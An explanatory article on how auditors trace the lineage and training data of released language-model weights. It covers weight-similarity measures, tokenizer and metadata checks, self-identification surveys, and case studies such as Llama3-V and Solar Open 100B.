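# Tracing the Ancestry and Training Data of Released AI Model Weights

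## How released models descend from one another, and what an auditor can test

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, its weights. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the running model. Others publish them, so anyone can download them, change them and release the result under a new name. Tracing such a model means finding out which earlier weights it descends from and what data its developers trained it on. The model's documentation is often no help. On Hugging Face, the main public site (or hub) for sharing models, uploaders may name a base model, but nobody checks the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which over 60% of models had no documented parentage.

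The reasons for tracing a model's ancestry are mostly practical. A base model's licence can bind its derivatives, and checking compliance means following the chain to grandchildren and beyond, as Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*. Ancestry also matters for credit, because a developer can advertise a modified copy of another model as "trained from scratch". Safety defects pass down too. Hostile prompts that attackers optimise against a base model work better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts they optimise against unrelated models. If a base model turns out to be poisoned, whoever has to withdraw it needs a list of everything built on it. The networking company Cisco, which publishes a free tool for tracing lineage, notes that organisations without lineage records cannot easily tell which of their other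 models share a fault.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They warn in the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model embedded in a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The report's recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the AI components in a product, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The usefulness of such an inventory depends on the quality of the lineage information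 in it.

### Weights and the random start

A model's weights are numbers stored in arrays called tensors. Most tensors are matrices, for example with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a mid-sized model has about seven billion weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model applies its weights to them in a sequence of layers. Each layer typically has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which transforms each position separately.

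Before training, the developer fills the tensors with random numbers. For OLMo 2, an openly documented model, the developers drew every number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Training then adjusts the numbers in many small steps so that the model predicts the next token better.

Lineage is testable because models trained from scratch start from random weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two lists of *n* independent random draws around zero, it typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√*n*, which is 0.001 for a million numbers. Training two models separately does little to increase the similarity between their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir got a cosine of 0.998 when they compared a compressed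 copy of Mistral-7B with its original, and 0.003 in a comparison with an unrelated model of the same shape.

### Ways of making one model from another

In fine-tuning, the developer loads the parent's weights and continues training on a smaller dataset. Ogawa and colleagues write this as θ′ = FT(θ, D, c), where θ′ is the child's weights, θ the parent's weights, D the dataset and c the training settings. How many weights change depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, while in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and receives a score for them. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the individual weights of released models with those of their parents. Supervised fine-tuning had left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning had left 36% to 92% unchanged.

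Rounding explains part of this. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format loses changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. An earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), found that 68.5% to 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. However, it counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which can hide real changes in very small weights. On either count, two models whose weights match exactly at a third of positions did not come to match by chance.

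Continued pretraining is the same operation on a much larger scale, often with hundreds of billions of tokens. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the software company Anysphere made its coding model Composer 2 by applying continued pretraining and then reinforcement learning to an existing general-purpose model. Cisco identifies Composer 2 as built partly on Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Continued pretraining changes the weights much more, but some trace of the original model can survive. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could still detect that Llemma, a mathematics model, descends from Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training.

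Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. The developer freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W′ = W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can publish the adapter as a small separate file, or add BA into W and release a full set of weights. After the addition, nearly every number in the matrix may have changed, but the difference between child and parent has rank 16 at most, so all its rows are mixtures of the same 16 patterns. Reinforcement learning that trains all the weights tends to show the opposite pattern, with Mukherjee and colleagues finding that few numbers changed but the differences had almost full rank.

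Quantisation rounds each weight to 8, 4 or even 3 bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and it needs no further training. Pruning removes parts of the model, either whole layers or rows and columns throughout (width pruning). The remaining weights are at first identical to the parent's, though they may sit at new positions in smaller matrices. Developers often train the pruned model further to recover lost performance.

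Merging combines two or more models, usually fine-tunes of the same base, by arithmetic on their weights. A common recipe is W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B), where W is a weight matrix in the merged model, B is the matching matrix in the base, and Wᵢ is the matching matrix in one fine-tune. The difference Wᵢ − B is that fine-tune's task vector, and λᵢ sets how much of it is added. Some recipes discard part of each task vector before adding the rest.

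Developers can also reuse an ordinary, "dense" model to build a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several parallel MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The developer fills the expert slots with copies of the dense model's MLP weights, adds a router and usually trains the model further. The new model has many more weights than the dense one.

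Distillation trains a student model to behave like a teacher by using the teacher's outputs, without copying its weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation a legitimate research technique but accused six Chinese companies of using it to extract restricted capabilities from American models. Comparing weights could neither confirm nor refute that accusation. A model can also inherit its weights from one model and learn its behavior from another. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B takes its weights from Alibaba's Qwen and learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

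In *Spanner*, Ritch (2026) measured how far apart two models end up after these operations. The distance ranges from 0 for identical models to about 1.571 (a right angle in radians) for models with nothing in common. Figures that cover more than one pair are medians.

| Relationship | Pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy and original | 1 | 0.020 |
| 4-bit copy and original | 1 | 0.258 |
| 3-bit copy and original | 1 | 0.528 |
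| Fine-tuned models | 59 | 0.141 |
| Merge and one of its parents | 32 | 0.146 |
| Width pruning | 3 | 1.056 |
| Continued pretraining | 9 | 1.441 |
| Pruning, then distillation | 2 | 1.565 |
| Distilled student and teacher | 4 | 1.568 |
| Independent models from different labs | 2,625 | 1.568 |

The distance between a derivative and its original is a poor guide to how much work went into the derivative. Rounding a model's weights to 3 bits moves it further than a typical fine-tune does, and models that began as pruned copies of a larger one are almost indistinguishable from unrelated models by this measure. A large distance therefore does not establish that two models are independent, though a small one is strong evidence of descent.

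### Why training data is a separate question

Training two models on the same text does not make their weights similar if they have no weights in common. Ritch compared two training runs of the research model Pythia-410M, one on the standard text collection and one on the same collection with duplicates removed. The distance between them was 0 before training, 0.38 after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end. Ritch takes this as evidence that the measure follows lineage and not data. The evidence that it does not follow data is convincing. But the two runs also started from the same weights, and by the end the measure could barely detect this, so finding a shared ancestor from before the bulk of training may need a more sensitive test.

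The questions of a model's ancestry and its training data overlap because a derivative model inherits the effects of its ancestors' training. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it was trained on, and Ogawa and colleagues showed that models derived from it inherit this increase. An auditor who finds signs that a model was trained on a particular book therefore cannot assume that the latest developer used the book, because a developer several generations earlier may have done so.

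### What an auditor can examine

An auditor who has a model's weights (white-box access) can compare them directly with another model's. The auditor can also run the model and record its activations, the intermediate values that each layer computes, or study its outputs, so every test that requires less access is still available.

Many providers offer only a service that answers queries. Some of these services return the probability the model assigned to each token in a text the auditor submits, which Ogawa and colleagues call gray-box access. These probabilities do not depend on random sampling, so even small differences between models can be informative. With only this access, they identified the correct parent 74% of the time in small family trees, where guessing would succeed at most 17% of the time. The test strongly favored the auditor, who knew the root of the tree and the full list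 of possible fine-tuning tasks, and held the actual training examples.

An auditor who can see only a model's text outputs (black-box access) has to estimate its tendencies from repeated answers, and similar tendencies have several possible causes. Ritch also ran PhyloLM, a method that compares models' replies to the same prompts. It measured a smaller distance between independent models from the same lab (0.779) than between independent models from different labs (1.159), although their weights were equally unrelated. Auditors often have to rely on text because the suspected source is closed, even when the suspect is open. Three of the seven teachers in Ritch's distillation set were closed models, so only their outputs could be compared.

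### Reading a test result

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that model B is related to model A. She computes a similarity score between them and gets 0.31. To find out how unrelated models score, she compares A with 99 models that she knows other developers trained from scratch. Two of them score 0.31 or higher.

Her null hypothesis is that A and B are independent. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. She counts B among the possible unrelated models and estimates the p-value as (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. This is not the probability that A and B are independent, which also depends on how plausible the suspicion was before the test. The estimate assumes that B, if unrelated to A, resembles the 99 models she chose.

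Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were drawn independently. Training both on the same data does not change that, and neither does training one on the other's outputs. Rejecting the null hypothesis of independence does not show how the two models are related, because B may descend from A, A from B, or both from a third model.

To use the score routinely, the auditor needs a threshold. She gathers 200 unrelated pairs and 50 pairs with known shared descent. At a threshold of 0.40, she flags 45 related pairs and two unrelated ones, which researchers report as "90% true positives at a 1% false positive rate". If she lowers the threshold to 0.25, she flags 49 related pairs but also ten unrelated ones. Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high in a large search, because comparing a suspect with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce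 about ten false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a lineage tool can make, so they accept more missed detections to avoid it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It can hide the errors that matter here. On one benchmark of 150 pairs, Ritch lists almost the same AUROC for two weight-comparison methods, HuRef (0.957) and Trace (0.959), but at a 1% false positive rate HuRef found 87% of the related pairs and Trace only 67%.

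The benchmark's size also limits the precision of such figures. It has 90 unrelated pairs, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows less than one false alarm, and the threshold has to be higher than the score of every unrelated pair. With no false alarms in 90 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%.

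## First checks: model cards, files, tokenizers and self-identification

The easiest checks are reading the small files that come with a model and asking the running model some questions. They rarely settle whether one model descends from another, but they usually show which candidate parents are worth a full weight comparison.

### The model card and its edit history

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder of files under version control. One of these files is the model card, a text document with structured metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's guide, *Model Cards*, uploaders can name a parent model in the `base_model` field, or list several parents for a merge. The site then labels the model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised copy or merge, unless the uploader sets the label.

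Most uploaders leave the base-model field empty. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found usable information about a base model in only 25.8% of the 2,751,212 repositories it checked in March 2026. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. Users also copy metadata from other repositories, so an entry can be wrong. An empty field is not evidence that a developer trained from scratch. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports an inconsistency only when an uploader has named a parent and the weights contradict it.

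The prose below the metadata is also worth reading because it can name a model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers about two million models, found cards for 67% of them, with a median length of 238 words. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how well the prose alone identifies the parent, using 2,055 models with known parents and cards without their metadata. A simple script listed the model names in each card in order of appearance. The correct parent was on the list in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it almost always came first. Every model in this test had a recorded parent, so the rate is probably lower for poorly documented models.

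*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) notes that repositories keep earlier versions of both model files and documentation. An auditor can therefore see when an uploader added, changed or removed a parent's name. The weights themselves can also change. In the card for prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, the developers say they merged two named models and then distilled from a stronger, unnamed one, but had uploaded the merge by mistake instead of the final distilled model. Two auditors who downloaded the model before and after such a correction would be testing different weights, so each should record the exact version.

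A date in a repository's history shows when someone saved a file there, which may be long after the training happened. Owners can hide or delete a repository, so it makes sense to save a copy before contacting them.

### File hashes and tensor lists

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's bytes. If two large weight files have the same hash, they are copies, though the hash does not show which came first. Different hashes show very little because, as Lan and colleagues point out, changing one byte changes the hash, however much else the two files share.

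Hashing each tensor separately is more useful. If a developer fine-tunes only some layers, the hashes of the others still match the parent's. But changing a single weight changes the hash of its whole tensor, so a child can share most of its weights with its parent without sharing any tensor hashes. Converting the weights to another number format also changes the hashes. The auditor should also check what a matching tensor contains, because some files include tensors of zeros, or tables that the software calculates from the model's dimensions, and these can match in unrelated models.

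The names and shapes of a model's tensors can be read without downloading its weights. In the common safetensors format, each file begins with a header that lists them, and Bin Adil and Aamir read these headers over the internet by downloading only a few kilobytes. If two models' lists match, the models have the same architecture. Different names don't prove that the architectures differ, because anyone can rename a tensor without changing its numbers. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) mentions Yi-34B, whose developer, 01.AI, used Meta's Llama architecture without credit and renamed two tensors. The renaming was a clue that 01.AI had borrowed the design, but it could not establish whether the company had also borrowed weights.

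### Configuration files and code

The configuration file, usually config.json, gives the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the vocabulary size and other settings. The Transformers software needs it to build an empty network before loading the weights. The file's `_name_or_path` entry sometimes names the model that the developer started from. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) prints the file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, where the entry is "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", probably its starting model. However, the entry may hold only the name of a folder on the developer's computer, and a developer can load another model's configuration and then train from random weights.

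The settings can also suggest how a model was made. Ajibode and colleagues compared parent models with their children and found that the children often lack general text-generation settings such as `temperature` and have new entries for a specific task or for quantisation. These differences help to distinguish a fine-tune from a quantised copy, but they do not identify the parent.

A shared architecture is weak evidence of descent because developers have good reasons to reuse a published design. It is known to work, and existing software can already run it. Cisco notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use many of the same building blocks. OpenLLaMA has the same tensor shapes as Llama, although its developers trained it independently. Cisco warns that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied weights. Yet according to Cisco, the first stage of its own tool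 can classify two models as related because their architecture specifications are identical, so users should check which stage produced the verdict.

A model can descend from one with a different architecture, since pruning and conversion to a mixture of experts both change the architecture. But a mismatch does rule out an ordinary fine-tune with no structural changes.

Some models come with their own program code. The auditor checks it for details that two programmers would be unlikely to produce separately, such as the same spelling mistake in a comment, the same unused function, or a variable that still has another project's name. These details can show that someone copied the code, but not that they copied the weights. Open-source licences often allow code to be copied, and a developer can run copied code with newly trained weights.

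### The tokenizer

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and gives each one a number from a list called its vocabulary. Many tokenizers also have a merge list, an ordered set of rules for joining short fragments into longer ones. To build the merge list, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats tens of thousands of times. The order of the rules depends on the sample, so the list also holds clues about training data.

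If two models' tokenizers have the same long merge list, at least one developer almost certainly reused an existing tokenizer, because developers working separately are very unlikely to produce identical lists. Vocabulary overlap is weaker evidence, since any two tokenizers built from English text will share many common words, so it is better to compare token IDs and merge order as well.

Reusing a tokenizer is normal. StableLM and Pythia both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and Cisco reports that they can look similar in a tokenizer comparison despite sharing no weights. Cisco's tool calculates tokenizer scores but leaves them out of its verdict to avoid false positives. Tokens that one team added for its own purposes are a better lead than the standard vocabulary, since fewer projects have a reason to use them.

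A new tokenizer can also hide real descent. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the tensor that turns token numbers into lists of values, with zeros. They then trained the model on 12 billion tokens of text with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. All the other weights came from Qwen, and the researchers' weight comparison still detected the relationship.

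### What the model calls itself

The last quick check is to ask the model who it is. The auditor should do this without a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the user's question, because these often include a name. When running the weights locally, she should also check the chat template, which formats the conversation and may insert a default system prompt. Hosted services are harder to control. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, excluded 25 others because every available provider added hidden instructions. The auditor can detect such instructions by sending a single word and checking whether the service counts far more tokens than it should.

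In a larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, 190 models answered eight short questions in eight languages, five times each. About 60% gave another model's name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Over 320 answers, a model with a 1% error rate would give at least one wrong name 96% of the time if its errors were independent. A single screenshot of a model introducing itself as ChatGPT is therefore almost no evidence of its origin.

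A wrong name deserves more attention when a model gives it consistently. When Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in roughly 95% to 100% of cases. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those answers included more than a dozen identities. Answers can also vary by language. Qwen2.5 models often misnamed themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish, but never in Chinese.

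Even if a model consistently gives the same wrong name, that does not show descent. A language model produces its name as it produces any other words, by predicting what is likely to come next. Its training text may include millions of words written by other chatbots, many of which introduce themselves. Unless its developer trains it firmly to give the right name, it may give the one it has seen most often where a chatbot names itself. For example, when OLMo's instruction-tuned versions give a wrong name, it is usually ChatGPT, although OLMo 2 started from random weights.

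Deliberate distillation can also make a model identify itself as another model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train their own models (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the accusation is correct, it could explain why Moonshot's Kimi models call themselves Claude, even if they share no weights with it. Claude has also identified itself as Qwen and DeepSeek, so the names alone are not enough to determine who trained on whose outputs.

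Li and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. They found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves, compared the models' outputs, and concluded that the cause was hallucination rather than reuse. Different outputs make a simple renamed copy unlikely, but they don't rule out reuse, because fine-tuning can change a model's outputs a great deal while leaving most of its weights close to the parent's.

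A correct name is not reassuring either, because developers can train a model to give one. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked models about their identity indirectly, for example inside a story or a picture, and followed up if a model avoided answering. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 61% of conversations, and its successor K2.6 did so in 11%. The rate fell from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers may have strengthened the models' identity training, but did not test this. An auditor can best use a name to choose which model to test next, and a little-known name deserves more weight than ChatGPT or Claude.

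### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

In 2024, outside users exposed a copied model largely through checks like these. On May 29, Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, a model for images and text. They claimed it cost less than $500 to train and performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V. Users soon noticed similarities to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese startup ModelBest.

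Both teams had built on Meta's Llama 3, according to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. Some resemblance was therefore inevitable, so the question was whether Llama3-V also contained the MiniCPM team's own work.

Yicai's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) adds that the code was very similar, with some variables renamed, and that the tokenizers matched, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. These similarities made it very likely that someone had copied code and files, but did not show that anyone had copied weights.

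Aljadery replied that his work predated MiniCPM's public release and that the team had taken only a tokenizer from another project, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. The edit history of OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-Llama3-V-2_5*, the original model's repository, dates its tokenizer file to May 19, ten days before the Llama3-V announcement. This date does not establish when Aljadery began, but if the special symbols were new, he could not have had a tokenizer containing them before the MiniCPM team created it. His claim that the team had reused only the tokenizer was harder to rule out from the files, since many honest developers reuse tokenizers.

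The strong clue was that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts from 475–221 BC, and made the same mistakes as the MiniCPM team's model. The MiniCPM team had spent months scanning and labelling the characters to train its model, and had never published the data. Neither a shared tokenizer nor a common origin in Llama 3 could plausibly explain the match. The shared mistakes were stronger evidence than the shared ability, because two models can learn the same correct reading from different sources but are unlikely to learn the same errors.

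The remaining alternative to copied weights was that someone had trained Llama3-V on MiniCPM's answers. A weight comparison could distinguish between the two. Either way, the ability came from MiniCPM, so the team had taken more than a tokenizer.

According to Yicai, the developers hid Llama3-V on Hugging Face to fix problems with running it. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that Sharma and Garg admitted on June 2 that "our architecture is very similar" and apologised the next day. They withdrew the model and said that Aljadery, who had written the code, had not answered their request for the training code. An auditor should ask early for training code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, because a developer who really trained a model can often supply them. Plagiarism Today points out that MiniCPM's Apache 2.0 licence would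 have allowed the reuse with proper attribution.

| Matching evidence | Innocent explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Declared base model | Copied metadata or a mistaken entry | Read the edit history, then compare weights with the named parent |
| Hash of a tensor | Zeros or values calculated from the model's dimensions | Check that the tensor holds trained weights; if so, establish who had it first |
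| Tensor names and shapes | Same published architecture | Compare weights |
| Configuration file | Reused design with newly trained weights | Look for a parent's name, then compare weights |
| Code and identifiers | Openly licensed code or a common template | Look for shared mistakes and compare dates |
| Tokenizer | Reuse of a public tokenizer | Look for unusual added tokens, then compare weights |
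| Name the model gives | Other models' outputs in its training text, or a hidden prompt | Repeat in several languages without a system prompt, then test the named model |

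## Comparing two sets of weights

When the quick checks point to a possible parent, an auditor who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Simple measures work well for ordinary fine-tunes. They have also led to two public accusations of copying, one of which collapsed within three days while the other remains unsettled. In both cases, the argument depended on how high unrelated models score on these measures.

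### Cosine similarity

To compare a matrix with the matching matrix in another model, the auditor flattens both, writing out their rows one after another as a single long list. For lists *a* and *b*, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Suppose an invented parent model has four weights, (2, −1, 3, −2). A fine-tuned child with weights (2.1, −1.1, 2.9, −2.0) has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the parent. An unrelated model with weights (−1, 2, 2, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0 with the parent, because the positive and negative products cancel. Exact cancellation is a coincidence with four weights, but with millions of weights, the products for unrelated models always nearly cancel.

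Fine-tuning keeps the cosine close to 1 because it starts from the parent's weights and takes relatively few, small steps. If the total change is *r* times the length of the parent's weight vector and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine is 1/√(1 + r²), so a 10% change lowers it only to 0.995. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.9998 between Llama 2 and the fine-tune Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, which corresponds to a change of about 2%.

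*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* shows how much noise it takes to lower the cosine substantially. It adds random noise to the embedding matrices of two models, then gives the models a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Noise, relative to weights | Cosine with original | Qwen3-0.6B test score | Llama-3.2-3B test score |
|---|---|---|---|
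| None | 1 | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| 10% | 0.995 | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 0.958 | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| 100% | 0.707 | 27.1% | 26.0% |
| 300% | 0.316 | 25.7% | 24.9% |

Both models performed close to chance while their cosine similarity with the original weights was still 0.707. Someone who tries to hide a copy by adding noise will therefore ruin the model before the similarity disappears. Further training, however, can move the weights a long way and keep the model working, as Ritch's distances for continued pretraining showed.

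On real models, this kind of measure clearly separates derivatives from independent models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested HuRef, which compares fingerprints computed from attention weights. Across 20 pairs of a base model and its derivative, the lowest score was 0.996. Of 27 pairs they classed as independent, 26 scored between −0.10 and 0.09. The exception was Llama 2 7B with DeepSeek LLM 7B, which scored 0.385, far above the other independent pairs but far below any derivative pair.

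Direct comparison only works if the two lists of weights line up. If one model is wider than the other, many weights have no counterpart. A copier can also reorder or rescale parts of a network without changing its outputs, and *FNF* (2026) notes that this can defeat simple weight comparisons. Other measures are designed to withstand these changes.

### When the numbers do not average zero

Unrelated models score near 0 because most weight matrices contain about as many positive numbers as negative ones, so the products largely cancel when added. If all the numbers in both lists are positive, all the products are positive and can't cancel.

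The list (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) rises and the list (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) falls, but their cosine is 2.98/3.02, or 0.987. The values in both lists are close to their shared average of 1, and the cosine reflects that average much more than the pattern around it.

Pearson correlation removes the problem by subtracting each list's own mean first:

r(a, b) = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · √Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the means of the two lists. Subtracting them gives (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1, the lowest possible value.

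Two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine. If each list's standard deviation is *c* times its mean and the lists are uncorrelated, their cosine is 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.99 when *c* is 10% and 0.95 when *c* is 23%. For ordinary weight matrices, whose mean is close to 0, cosine and Pearson correlation are almost equal. An auditor can compute both, and a large gap between them suggests that the cosine comes largely from the lists' nonzero means.

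### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

On December 30, 2025, the South Korean startup Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government project to develop independent Korean models. The project required its five teams to train their models from scratch and was due to eliminate one team in January. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

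Ko had compared the models' layer-normalisation weights. Each layer rescales its values to a standard size twice, before attention and before the MLP, and each time multiplies every value by its own learned factor. Each of these steps has 4,096 factors in these two models. Ko found similarities of 96.8% in certain sections, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Sionic AI's later re-analysis puts the cosine similarity in his original report at 0.99. Such a value would be almost impossible without copying if these factors behaved like ordinary weights.

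In a follow-up post, Ko wrote that the two models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution. He conceded that similar structures and training code would naturally cause this, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. He then made the much weaker charge that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit.

Upstage replied the next day at a briefing that it also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints, Digital Today reported. He argued that the normalisation factors of any two language models will have a high cosine similarity, and compared Ko's finding to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents. He answered the charge about code by saying that major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. He said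 Upstage had used openly licensed code to run the model and had since corrected the licence notice.

Kim also pointed to the tokenizer. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 entries and shares 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the other model's. He put the usual overlap within a model family at over 70%. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom tokenizer trained on text with extra Korean, which fits with the low overlap, but a new tokenizer is only weak evidence of new weights.

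On January 3, Ko apologised for going public before further internal checks. His company, Sionic AI, then published a re-analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which withdrew the technical conclusion. It also added two comparisons missing from the original argument, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, an unrelated Microsoft model with the same width of 4,096.

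| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 on average, up to 0.99 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Base model and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi's cosine similarity with GLM was as high as the highest value Ko found for Solar, so Solar's cosine similarity was not evidence of copying. Solar's Pearson correlations with GLM were similar to those of unrelated models. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 0.016, positive or negative, by chance.

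As another control, the re-analysts compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, layer 10 of Solar should resemble layer 10 of GLM much more than layer 30 of GLM. The average cosine was 0.950 for layers at the same depth and 0.940 for the others, and the average correlations were 0.013 and 0.011. Ko could have run this control on the data he already had, because it requires no third model.

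INTELLECT-3's developers did not freeze the normalisation factors during fine-tuning, so the comparison tested whether the pattern survives training. Fine-tuning changed more than 90% of the factors in the first three layers and fewer than 10% from the fourteenth layer on, but the changes were so small that the correlation stayed close to 1.

A correlation of 0.01 does not show that Solar was trained from scratch. Sionic AI cautioned that the normalisation factors it compared make up less than 0.0002% of a model with 100 billion weights and cannot settle the question alone. Someone who had copied the large matrices could have reset these few numbers. Their small share also did not justify Kim's claim that the other 99.9996% of Solar was completely different, because the factors contain no information about how the rest of the two models compare.

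Upstage's training record was better evidence in its favor. If later checkpoints lead from an early one with nearly random weights to the released weights, the model is unlikely to have started as a copy. According to Newsspace, South Korea's science ministry accepts a model as trained from scratch if its weights started at random and reviewers have verified its complete training logs and checkpoints. KoreaTechDesk reported that the ministry planned another round of verification for Solar.

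### Standard-deviation curves

A coarser comparison also works on models with different widths. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used the four matrices in the attention part of each layer. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. The researchers computed the standard deviation of all the weights in each matrix. For a model with *L* layers, the query matrices give the curve

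S^Q = (σ₁^Q, σ₂^Q, …, σ_L^Q)

and the other three kinds give similar curves. The researchers rescaled every curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed the Pearson correlation between the matching curves of two models. The overall score is the average of the four correlations. If one model has fewer layers, they stretched its curve to the length of the other by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points.

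The score uses the standard deviations of attention matrices because a developer who turns a dense model into a mixture of experts ("upcycling") rebuilds the MLP part but can keep the attention part. It leaves out normalisation factors because they are easy to manipulate. Reordering the numbers in a matrix doesn't change the score, since it doesn't change their standard deviation.

The disadvantage is that the method reduces a matrix of perhaps 16.8 million weights to a single number. If someone randomly shuffled the weights inside every attention matrix, the model would stop working, but its curves would still correlate perfectly with the original's. The curves may also depend on the architecture and training settings, so two separately trained models could have similar curves because their developers made similar choices.

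### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

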